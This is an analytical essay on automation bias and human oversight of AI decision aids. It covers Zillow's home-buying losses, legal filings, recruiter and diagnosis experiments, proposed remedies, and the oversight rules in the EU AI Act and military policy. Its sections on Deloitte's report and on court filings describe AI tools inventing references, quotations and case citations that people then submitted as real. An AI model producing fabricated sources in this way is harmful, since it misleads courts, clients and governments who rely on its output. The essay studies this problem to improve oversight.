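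In the third quarter of 2021, Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). It wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million that quarter because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for, and it expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter (Zillow, 2021). According to Fortune (2021), the company expected to lose 5% to 7% on the houses it owned or had agreed to buy, well outside its 2-point limit. Zillow closed its home-buying programme and cut a quarter of its staff.

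Managers had made the problem worse. *What Went Wrong With Zillow?*, a Wall Street Journal investigation (Parker and Putzier, 2021), traces the trouble to early 2021, when Zillow was making more money than it had expected but buying too few homes to meet its annual target. It was also falling behind its main competitor, Opendoor. According to the investigation, executives responded with Project Ketchup, a plan that involved offering prices well above what the algorithm and the company's analysts had picked as market value.

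If the model valued a house at $400,000, and Zillow bought it for $420,000 and later sold it for $400,000, the forecast was correct and the loss came from the decision to pay more. So some of Zillow's losses probably came from overriding the model rather than trusting it, but the published figures don't show how much.

It is less clear how free Zillow's staff were to lower a price they thought was wrong. An anonymous source told The Real Deal (2021) that the company used pricing specialists, and occasionally estate agents, to resolve discrepancies and find comparable sales. The report says Zillow still relied mostly on the Zestimate. This fits the mandated route, but one anonymous account is weak evidence that managers stopped specialists from correcting prices.

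Zillow's managers also chose how fast to expand. ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* quotes the company as saying that the business would be consistently profitable only at a large scale. But by buying three homes for every one it sold, Zillow committed money to new purchases before it could learn whether the earlier ones had made money.

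Zillow first blamed a labour shortage for pausing home purchases, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported. By then, two-thirds of the Zillow listings examined by analysts at KeyBanc were priced below what the company had paid, according to BloombergQuint. The average discount was 4.5%, although part of it reflected Zillow's hurry to sell. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, later said that home prices had proved far more unpredictable than the company had anticipated. That is true, but he left out the decision to pay more than the model recommended.

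### Deloitte's invented references

Zillow's mistakes showed up in its accounts. An error in a consultant's report may go unnoticed unless a reader happens to know the subject.

Deloitte Australia charged the federal government A$440,000, about US$290,000, to review the computer system behind the Targeted Compliance Framework, under which jobseekers can lose benefits for failing to meet their obligations. The final report was dated 4 July 2025. Emails released by DEWR, the employment department that commissioned the review, show that a welfare academic noticed many errors and contacted a journalist. The Australian Financial Review published the first story on 22 August.

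In October 2025, Deloitte admitted that it had used AI to produce the report and agreed to a partial refund. According to Tadros and Karp (2025), in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*, the report contained three academic references to nonexistent works and an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment. A new version dropped more than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes. Deloitte (2025) apologised to the department on 14 October. The new version also needed corrections, and another version replaced it in February 2026, according to DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

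The invented references make Deloitte's other claims harder to trust, because readers can't tell which ones anybody checked. They don't prove that Deloitte was wrong about the computer system, which it had spent about six months examining.

Checking the references would have cost very little. Looking up 150 references in a library catalogue, at two minutes each, would take five hours. At A$400 an hour, that would cost A$2,000, less than half a percent of Deloitte's fee. Deloitte's admission does not show whether its staff trusted the AI too much or each assumed that a colleague had checked the list.

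### Invented cases in court

Lawyers have made the same mistake far more often, or at least courts have caught them more often. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database called *AI Hallucination Cases*, which covers court decisions that deal with AI-generated falsehoods, mostly citations of cases that do not exist. *AI Hallucination Cases* includes decisions in which the court found or implied that somebody had relied on such material, along with a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed.

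The database listed 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026 and 2,184 on 10 October, of which 1,492 were American. Vaquill AI (2026), which sells legal data, found that 885 of the American cases involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. The number involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

Large law firms with strict rules have also filed documents containing AI errors. On 9 April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the most prestigious firms on Wall Street, filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy case. Lawyers at an opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, found false citations in it. The ABA Journal's *Elite Wall Street law firm apologizes for error-laden motion created by AI* reports about three dozen errors. Some were apparently invented passages attributed to real cases, and others were clerical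 errors that the firm said were unrelated to AI.

Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) told the judge in a letter that its lawyers must complete two training modules before using generative AI. The training includes the instruction to "trust nothing and verify everything". Whoever prepared the motion did not follow this policy, and the firm's separate review of citations also missed the errors.

### Why lawyers who could have checked did not

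A lawyer knows how to look up a case, so lack of skill can't explain these errors. Some lawyers blame deadlines. In May 2026 a partner at another American firm, Jason Greaves, told a judge that he had used Claude to draft a motion because of "tight time constraints", according to Bloomberg Government's *Lawyers Apologize for Fake AI Quotes in Trump Mass Layoffs Case* (2026). The motion contained fake quotations. Lawyers apologising to a judge have an obvious reason to blame deadlines, but checking every quotation does use up some of the time that drafting with AI saves.

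In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case that made fake AI-generated citations a well-known problem, lawyers in New York used ChatGPT partly because their research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases. Their filing cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court and the opposing side questioned these, the lawyers submitted what they said were copies, which ChatGPT had also produced. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000, mainly for standing by the false cases after they were challenged.

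Firms that buy a specialist tool still need to check its output. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites 2025 research that found legal research products designed to look up real sources still produced false material at rates of 17% to 33%. These tools may be harder to use safely in one respect, because someone who only confirms that a case exists will miss a false quotation attributed to it.

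A lawyer might seem to gain little by checking citations. Suppose, using invented figures, that a motion has 40 citations, that confirming each case exists takes a minute, and that finding the passage and comparing it with the motion takes another four. At $600 an hour, those 200 minutes would cost $2,000. Among American cases in which a lawyer had to pay something, Vaquill AI found that the median amount was $3,000. If that were all the lawyer stood to lose, checking would be worth the money only if the chance of being caught and penalised were above two-thirds.

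Some lawyers have lost much more. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reports that a firm in Illinois and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the firm that found their false citations. The Volokh Conspiracy's *One of the 100 Biggest American Law Firms Pays >$50K* (2025) describes a similar payment by a firm with more than 1,600 lawyers. If a firm could lose $59,500, a check that costs $2,000 is worthwhile when the risk of that loss is above 3.4%. Damage to the firm's reputation and harm to the client raise the stakes further, and lawyers have a duty to protect their clients whatever the fine.

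Knowing about the risk does not always prevent over-reliance. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and still filed a document containing false quotations attributed to real cases. When somebody pointed them out, he removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases. The court ordered him to pay $2,500.

### Does a better system make recruiters less careful?

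Court cases show that professionals skip checking AI output, but not whether the system's quality affects how carefully they check. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, who also led the experiment with consultants, tested this on recruiters.

Dell'Acqua's theory in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* is that people check less as a system improves, which can make the final decisions worse. In his model, a recruiter can accept a recommendation or spend effort to find the right answer for certain. Suppose avoiding that effort is worth a tenth as much to her as a correct decision, so she checks only when the recommendation has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. If the chance is 15%, she checks and makes no mistakes. If a better system cuts it to 8%, she stops checking and gets 8% of decisions wrong. She is better off because the effort she saves is worth more to her than the correct decisions she loses, but her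 employer gets worse decisions.

To test the theory, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters through an online platform. Each reviewed 44 applications for a software job and decided whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so he knew which decisions were correct. He paid the recruiters their usual hourly wage and a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

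He randomly assigned the recruiters to work alone or with a system that was right about 75%, 85% or more than 99% of the time, and told them which they had. They practised on 12 applications with feedback, the last eight with the AI. The main results cover the other 32 applications and leave out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. The table adjusts for recruiters' backgrounds.

| | No AI | 75% accurate | 85% accurate | Over 99% accurate |
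|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Score that includes confidence (1–10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |

In the experiment's clearest result, recruiters with the 75% system spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% system. However, those with the 85% system took about as long as those with no AI. The weaker system therefore seems to have made recruiters look harder, rather than the better one making them careless.

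The evidence that the better system led to worse decisions is weaker. The share of correct decisions differed by one percentage point, which could easily be due to chance. The difference was borderline statistically significant on the score that also accounts for recruiters' confidence.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that recruiters with the 85% system would have been right 85% of the time if they had accepted every recommendation. Overriding it in the wrong cases lowered their accuracy by more than ten percentage points. By this standard they relied on it too little, even though they may also have looked too briefly at the applications it got wrong. Collins doubts that the difference in accuracy would appear if the experiment were repeated. He also notes that the instructions described the 85% system more warmly, as well as giving it a higher accuracy figure, so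 the wording may have affected how recruiters behaved.

Dell'Acqua's model assumes that a recruiter who makes an effort always gets the right answer. In the experiment, recruiters working alone were wrong more than a quarter of the time, so persuading them to work harder could not have helped as much as the model predicts. Extra effort might help that much in a task where an expert can find the right answer by looking, such as checking a quotation.

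Recruiters who reported considerable experience gained more than others only from the weakest system. The nearly perfect one raised their share of correct decisions by 10.9 percentage points, compared with 16.8 for less experienced recruiters. The experienced recruiters were more inclined to use their own judgement, whether or not the system needed correcting.

### Confidence and critical thinking at work

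A survey gives a broader but less exact picture of office work. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) asked 319 knowledge workers when they think critically while using generative AI and how much effort it takes. All of them used such tools at least weekly, and they described 936 examples from their own work.

In Campus Technology's *Study* (2025), people with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking about its output, while people with more confidence in their own skills reported more. This fits the idea that trust in a system replaces checking, and it matches the link with trust that Shaw and Nave found in their puzzle experiments.

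But the survey can't show that confidence caused people to think less. Someone who asks an AI system to tidy up an email has good reason to be confident in it and to think little about the result. The figures also depend on how well people remember and describe their own thinking. The researchers had no independent measure of whether the AI was right in the 936 examples, so the survey does not show how many of these people relied on it too much.

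### What the public record leaves out

Cases like Deloitte's become public because somebody caught the error, and the total number of decisions is rarely known. The 361 American cases involving lawyers in 2026 would be 0.7% of AI-assisted filings if there were 50,000 such filings, but 0.007% if there were five million. The rise in cases since 2023 could mean that lawyers have become less careful, that more of them use AI, or that judges and opponents have started looking for false citations. All three have probably contributed, but the database can't show how much each did.

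The record also over-represents errors that are easy to prove. Anyone with access to a legal database can show that a cited case does not exist. It is much harder to show that a lawyer missed the best argument because an AI system didn't suggest it, or that a consultant recommended the wrong strategy because an AI summary left out an awkward interview. These omissions may do more damage than invented citations, but a client who receives a well-written memo has little reason to look for them.

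A company with detailed records may still not know what caused a loss. Zillow had a purchase price for every house and would eventually have a sale price, which is far more data than most organisations have. But its total loss combined the effects of bad forecasts, generous offers and a hurried exit.

### How business differs from war

Some business decisions give quicker feedback than military ones and are easier to reverse, but there are large differences within business too.

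| Decision | How an error comes to light | Can anybody undo it? | Who bears most of the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a house | The house sells for less, months later | Only by selling at a loss | The company and its staff |
| Filing false citations | The other side or the judge checks them | Usually, with a corrected filing | The opponent, the court, the client and the lawyer |
| Ending a patient's care | The patient appeals, which few do | Sometimes, if the appeal is quick enough | The patient |
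| Striking a building | Somebody investigates the damage | No | The people in and around it |

Zillow bore much of its own loss and shut down the programme within weeks of pausing purchases. When the harm falls on others, an organisation can continue for much longer. The dispute over naviHealth's targets shows that this can happen in business as well as in war. Lawyers fall somewhere in between. A New York judge, Linda Kevins, complained that false citations waste the court's and the opposing party's time and money, according to AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). But Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers who file them still win because they were right about the rest of the case.

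Fast feedback is of limited use when a decision can't be reversed. The Patriot crews could learn soon after firing that they had hit a friendly aircraft, but the Tornado's crew was already dead.

In court, opposing lawyers can catch errors before the judge relies on them, because each side has a reason to look for mistakes in the other's documents. Sullivan & Cromwell's partner learned of the errors a week after the motion was filed, from opponents who had the document, the skill to check it and a client who would benefit if they found a mistake. Nobody with the same access, skill and incentive to find errors reviews a military target list before a strike.

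## What reduces over-reliance, and what do the rules require?

Most organisations have no opponent looking for their mistakes, so their own staff have to catch a system's errors. Which remedy helps depends on whether staff follow bad advice out of trust or under pressure. A remedy can also make people reject good advice, which does harm when the system is usually right.

### Warnings about AI error

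The easiest remedy is to tell people that the system makes mistakes. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested this in three experiments. Participants played doctors who checked tissue samples for a fictitious disease by judging whether most of the cells were dark or light. For the first 60 samples, they saw an AI system's recommendation, which was wrong on ten. Those ten samples all had the same fairly close 60–40 split between dark and light cells, so the errors were systematic.

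In the first experiment, the researchers told one group that 20% of the recommendations were wrong and another that 80% were correct, which is the same information. In the other two experiments, they warned some participants that AI systems can make mistakes and can be biased. The table shows how often people misjudged the samples that the AI got wrong. The figures for the second experiment are averages across two versions of the task.

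| Experiment | Warned | Not warned | Working without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | 13% ("20% wrong") or 20% ("80% correct") | 29% | Not tested |
| 2 (198 people online) | 17% | 30% | Not tested |
| 3 (243 people online) | 32% | 35% | 4% |

Vicente and Matute conclude that stressing a system's errors works better than stressing its accuracy, but the two groups in the first experiment did not differ significantly. The general warning clearly helped in the second experiment, but in the third it made no significant difference while the AI was on. Across those two experiments, the error rate was about 24% with the warning and 32% without it, so the warning probably reduces errors somewhat but doesn't prevent most of them.

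Over-reliance doesn't seem to come mainly from not knowing the error rate. In the first experiment, participants who received no information estimated that 22% of the recommendations were wrong. Their estimate was the closest of the three groups' to the true figure of 17%, yet they followed the wrong recommendations most often.

The warning did not lead people to reject much good advice. In the third experiment, people working without AI misjudged 13% of the samples with the reverse split, on which the AI was right. With the AI's help, warned participants misjudged 5% of them and unwarned participants 3%. But the task was easy enough that people seldom needed help. In the earlier study of miscalibrated confidence, a warning that the AI was overconfident did make people reject more of its correct advice.

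A general warning also gives an analyst no reason to doubt the AI's output more for a river delta than for a desert. More specific information might help, but Vicente and Matute cite an experiment in which participants still followed an AI's wrong advice after researchers had explained its limitations and likely sources of error.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another approach is to make people think before they can accept the advice. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, describes a 2021 experiment in which Buçinca and colleagues tested three ways of doing this. The 199 participants chose substitutes for ingredients in food. Some answered first and could change their answer after seeing the AI's, some saw the AI's answer only if they asked for it, and some had to wait for it.

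When the AI was wrong, these participants followed its advice less than people who immediately received its answer with an explanation or an estimate of its uncertainty. When the AI was right, both groups did about equally well, so the extra step did not seem to make people reject good advice. But participants trusted these designs less and found them more tiring. People who enjoy mental effort benefited most, though they may have needed the help least.

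Later tests of having people decide before they see the AI's advice have had mixed results. In an experiment by Agudo and colleagues, people judging a defendant's guilt were more likely to agree with a wrong AI assessment if they saw it before forming their own view. Cabitza and colleagues found that radiologists and cardiologists who saw the AI's advice first made more accurate diagnoses overall, but wrong advice swayed them more. Those who decided first tended to cling to their own answer when the AI disagreed, and to trust the AI too much when it agreed. In Kokje and colleagues' experiment with faces, deciding first made no significant difference to overall accuracy.

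Deciding first also takes much of the time that the system was supposed to save. An organisation could limit the practice to a random sample of cases and to kinds of case on which nobody has tested the system. The random sample would also show how often experts disagree with the system when they haven't seen its answer.

### Explanations, confidence scores and prompts to check

Romeo and Conti found that explanations of an AI system's reasoning often fail to reduce over-reliance and sometimes increase it. Complicated explanations add to a busy person's workload, and very simple ones can hide the system's uncertainty. People may also treat the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent. Explanations might still help an expert spot a bad reason.

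In one experiment in the review, 92 radiologists read mammograms, some with heatmaps that highlighted the areas that led to the AI's suggestion. The heatmaps improved accuracy when the AI was right but tended to encourage over-diagnosis when it was wrong, probably because radiologists focused on the highlighted areas and neglected the rest. The overall differences between the groups were not significant.

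Explanations did reduce over-reliance in an experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which 731 people solved mazes, when the task was hard and the explanation was easy to use. This makes sense if people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. A list of reasons why a building looks like a depot leaves an analyst with almost as much work as before, whereas a link to last month's property record would let her check the AI's label in seconds. A lawyer would gain more from a link to the quoted passage than from a paragraph about why the case is relevant. Such explanations shouldn't make people reject good advice, because a quick check will usually confirm it.

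A confidence score gives the expert less to check, and its value depends on whether it falls when the system is likely to be wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues found that showing confidence made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. Even when the score is accurate, people who distrust every low-confidence answer will reject some that are right.

Romeo and Conti think getting people to check an AI's advice is more promising than explaining the advice to them. They cite an experiment by Kupfer and colleagues in which 93 people chose job candidates with an AI dashboard. Participants who knew the system might make errors checked its recommendations more thoroughly. Those who checked more thoroughly made more accurate decisions, though this may be partly because careful people are better at the task anyway.

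Telling people to check may not be enough, since it had no reliable effect on Skitka's students. The review also left out conference papers, where computer scientists publish much of their work on the subject, so its conclusion about checking is plausible but needs more testing.

### Practice with failures

Training can show people what a system's failures look like. In Skitka's experiment with pairs, training reduced commission errors but not omission errors. It may also partly explain why the West Point cadets resisted wrong advice.

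The order in which people see a system's strengths and weaknesses also affects how much they rely on it. In an experiment by Nourani and colleagues, participants who saw the strengths first relied on the system more and made more errors. Those who saw the weaknesses first made fewer errors but underestimated what the system could do. A training course that opens with a series of spectacular system failures may therefore cause under-reliance. Nourani and colleagues recommend showing users both correct and wrong outputs before they start work.

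What people learn in training may fade during months of correct recommendations. An organisation can keep them alert by planting errors in ordinary work, much as airport security software adds fake weapons to X-ray images of bags. The section chief might insert wrong labels for sites whose use he knows, record whether the analyst catches them, and tell her immediately afterwards.

Planted errors would also measure how well people check. If an analyst catches 12 out of 20, her true catch rate could plausibly be from 36% to 81%. If her section catches 120 out of 200, the range for the section narrows to about 53% to 67%. A few dozen planted errors can therefore reveal a problem in a section, but judging one person fairly takes many more.

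The experimental support is indirect. In Parasuraman and colleagues' simulator, people caught more failures when the automation's reliability varied, and planted errors would create some of that variation. But if people see more errors than the system makes on its own, they may start rejecting good advice. The chief should also plant correct labels that look surprising and count how often she rejects them. He must remove every planted error before anyone acts on it, so it is much safer to plant errors in a training copy of a target list than in the live one.

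Another proposed remedy is to hold people accountable for their decisions. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in 2000 that students who were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors. But Romeo and Conti say that accountability lacks empirical support, mainly because Kupfer and colleagues found that emphasising participants' responsibility did not make them check significantly more.

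The two results may be compatible, because reminding people that they are responsible is weaker than making them expect to justify their answers. In the workplace, the effect would also depend on what they have to justify. People who must explain every time they override the system, but never when they accept its advice, have a new reason to follow it whether the advice is good or bad.

### Systems that abstain or raise an alert

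Unlike these remedies, the system itself could sometimes show the analyst which images to doubt. Developers first choose a measure of how unfamiliar or doubtful an image is, such as the system's confidence, the disagreement among several separately trained models, or the distance between the image and the most similar training images. They then calculate this measure for test images with known answers and pick a cut-off. When a new image crosses the cut-off, the system either withholds its label, which researchers call abstaining, or shows the label with an alert. A person then decides the case.

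Choosing a cut-off means balancing missed cases against false alarms. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that one image in ten is out of scope, that the system is right on 95% of in-scope and 60% of out-of-scope images, and that the expert alone is right on 80% of both. Suppose also that the alert catches 80% of the out-of-scope images, and that the expert sets the system's label aside whenever she sees an alert. If she always followed the system instead, she would be right on 91.5% of all images.

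| Share of in-scope images that trigger a false alarm | Share of alerts that are justified | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | 92.4% |
| 10% | 47% | 91.8% |
| 20% | 31% | 90.4% |

The alert improves accuracy only if the false-alarm rate is below about 12%. If one image in a hundred is out of scope, the rate has to be below about 1%. False alarms lower accuracy here because the expert discards good labels. If she instead responded to each alert with a 20-minute check that always finds the right answer, false alarms would only take up her time. In the middle row, though, she would have to make 170 checks for every 1,000 images, which would take about 57 hours. People who find that most alerts are false may also start ignoring them.

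Tests suggest that alerts based on current confidence signals would often produce too many false alarms. Steyvers and colleagues found that language models' internal probabilities were higher for a correct answer than for an incorrect one 75% to 78% of the time. If the probabilities for correct and incorrect answers follow bell curves of equal width, a cut-off that catches 80% of the wrong answers would also flag 40% to 46% of the right ones. Newer models may have better signals, but these alerts would still miss confident errors like those of the Air Force targeting system.

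Other methods compare a batch of recent cases with the training data, as in *Failing Loudly*. A large batch makes a shift easier to detect, so the section chief might learn from such a method that this month's images differ from the ones the developers used. He could then order new tests, but the analyst still wouldn't know which labels are wrong.

Some alerts need no machine learning. If the developers publish the conditions in which they tested the system, a rule can compare them with each image's coordinates and flag every image of a river delta. Another rule can flag any image more than a year old, which would have caught the desert warehouse. These rules are cheap to build and easy to understand, but they catch only the differences someone thought to list.

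Every alert, including the flags that Central Command added to Maven after Minab, also creates a risk of omission errors. Users need to know how many bad cases pass without a flag, and the only way to find out is to check a sample of unflagged cases by hand.

### When staff have no real choice

An alert doesn't help an expert who isn't allowed to act on it. Her employer has to let her override the system and protect her when she does so for a good reason. To protect her, it also has to examine the advice she accepts as closely as the advice she rejects. In the earlier example of lopsided penalties, equal scrutiny would lower the analyst's threshold for overriding a label from 80% to 50%.

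If people could override AI advice more freely, they would probably reject more good advice too. The recruiters with the 85% system and the fact-checkers using GPT-4o were free to disagree, and both groups overruled correct advice too often. An employer who protects overrides should therefore tell staff how their overrides turned out. People can learn from feedback on both accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice. A fixed quota of overrides would replace one arbitrary target with another.

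If a rule has to stay, staff can record their dissent. The analyst would enter the system's label and write "probably a pumping station" beside it. The note doesn't by itself cause anyone to reject good advice, and later readers can see that the label is in dispute. It only helps if someone who can change the decision reads it, which naviHealth's case managers could not count on.

Researchers have partly tested whether giving people more time to check AI advice reduces over-reliance. In a 40-person experiment by Cao and colleagues, people relied more on the AI's suggestion when they had less time for the final decision. More time to study the problem beforehand made them trust their own judgement, which could also lead them to reject good advice if that judgement is poor. These effects varied by task, and Shaw and Nave's 30-second limit did not make people follow wrong advice more often.

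A fallback is a way to keep working without the system, and managers neglect it because it takes much more staff time. If labelling an image takes four minutes with the system and 24 minutes with a proper check, forty images need 16 hours instead of less than three. A headquarters that suspends the system in river deltas must therefore find several more analysts or accept far fewer labels. It can prepare by deciding in advance which images matter most and by having staff label some images without the system every month. This practice reduces output in ordinary weeks but may slow the loss of skill.

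Hardly anyone has tested these remedies where managers press people to follow a system. The experiments that Romeo and Conti describe mostly involve individuals who are free to reject the advice. An insurer could easily design a useful trial by dropping its length-of-stay target in a randomly chosen half of its offices and comparing overrides, appeals and patients' health. But the employer that would have to run such a trial usually set the target itself.

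### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act addresses automation bias in its rule on human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. Under the current text, given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must supply these systems in a way that enables overseers to understand their limits, interpret their output, and stop them. Providers must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on the output, and to disregard or override the output in any particular situation.

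The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, lists some credit scoring and software that sorts job applications as high-risk uses. Using AI for a consultant's report or a company's bid for a house would not normally count. Article 2 of the Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so Article 14 would not apply to a system such as Maven.

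The oversight rule is not yet in force for anyone. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were late. The rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products on 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The amendment also softened a separate duty on staff training. Employers previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now have to take measures to help them develop that knowledge.

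Article 14 deals better with over-trust than with pressure to follow the system. A provider could arguably meet the awareness requirement with a warning, which the experiments suggest would have a modest effect. The power to override matters more, but it is of little use to a case manager who could lose her job for using it. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to give overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A strict reading might rule out targets that penalise staff for justified overrides, though the article doesn't mention such targets.

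*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, makes the related criticism that the Act concentrates on providers and does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias. A software provider can't see, for example, that a customer has doubled its staff's caseload.

The most concrete rule covers remote biometric identification, such as face matching. Before anyone acts on a match, at least two competent people must verify it separately. If each would independently miss one wrong match in five, both would miss only one in 25. The real gain will be smaller, because photographs that mislead the system often mislead people too. Separate checks should still work better than the shared monitoring in Skitka's crews. The law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum where other legislation treats the double check as disproportionate.

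### Rules for armed forces

The main American policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not systems that analyse intelligence or recommend targets. They argue that policymakers have neglected these systems because a person still makes the final decision, even though the software has already shaped it.

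Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the directive to name an accountable person for each engagement involving such a system, and to require operators to review every AI-generated target carefully at each stage. They also want the Pentagon to log how the system produced each recommendation and to train commanders as well as operators. The reviews would directly address what officers described in Gaza, where some spent 20 seconds on each name. But if the rule doesn't set a pace or provide staff, it could easily add sign-offs without making the checks more careful. The accountable person may also just be blamed for mistakes if they don't control the pace or the staffing.

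*The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) identifies two international texts that mention automation bias. One is the 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which is not legally binding and covers military AI broadly, including decision aids. It calls for states to train personnel to understand the limits of their systems and reduce the risk of automation bias. The other is a draft that a UN group of government experts was working on in 2025. It concerns lethal autonomous weapons, so it would probably not cover a system that recommends a target to an officer who then decides.

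The law of war already covers the use of decision aids because it regulates attacks, whatever software is used to plan them. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. The United States has not joined the protocol, but a legal analysis in Just Security describes the duty as binding customary law. How much verification is feasible depends on the time and resources available. A crew with a minute to identify a possible missile can do far less than planners with a month to examine a fixed building.

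*Just Security*'s analysis finds the strike in Minab hard to reconcile with the duty to verify targets, since the school was visible in public satellite images and the record was years out of date. Failing to take reasonable steps to verify a target is itself a violation, so a commander can't meet the duty by pointing out that a system recommended the target or raised no alert.

Punishing anyone is much harder. A war crime generally requires intent, and an error that began with an old database entry would fall well short of that standard. The analysis suggests American military law offers a more realistic charge, dereliction of duty, which covers negligence by service members. Prosecutors would still have to tie the failure to a particular person, which is difficult when an analyst, a targeting officer and a lawyer each assumed somebody else had checked.

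### Can people do what the rules ask?

Ben Green (2021) objects to the basic idea behind many of these rules. He surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and argues that they mistakenly assume people can reliably tell when an algorithm is wrong. If they can't, requiring a human overseer provides little protection. It may even do harm, because the overseer's presence makes a flawed system seem acceptable and lets vendors and agencies avoid responsibility for it.

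Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm for a particular decision, and to produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, before adopting it. The public would then review the case through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval. Many organisations instead introduced a system first and found out later whether anyone could catch its errors.

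The best reply is that people's ability to oversee a system depends heavily on conditions that organisations control. Kahn agrees that putting a person in front of a machine creates a false sense of security. But she argues that armed forces, which have decades of experience with complex automation, can shape how people use AI through testing, doctrine and rigorous training. Sometimes they should keep people from intervening. The US Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch, because manual corrections make crashes more likely.

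The evidence supports part of this reply. People who knew enough about birds corrected many of an AI's errors and outperformed it, and officials who went back to the original intelligence stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes Green himself as saying that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review. Managers could give overseers more time, and those who fail for lack of it might then succeed.

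However, an organisation's control over its users can increase over-reliance as well as reduce it. The US Army trained Patriot crews to trust their system, and two allied aircraft were lost. Kahn's reply shows that good oversight is possible, but an organisation still has to show that its own overseers catch errors, which is close to what Green asks for. It could do this by planting errors and checking a sample of accepted recommendations.

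Public approval is harder to apply in war, since an army can't publish the weaknesses of its targeting software without helping its enemies. A legislative committee or an inspector with security clearance could review the evidence in private. They would need to know how often staff caught wrong recommendations at the pace of a real campaign, because a test with unlimited time would reveal little about how well staff catch errors when they have a thousand targets to review in a day.
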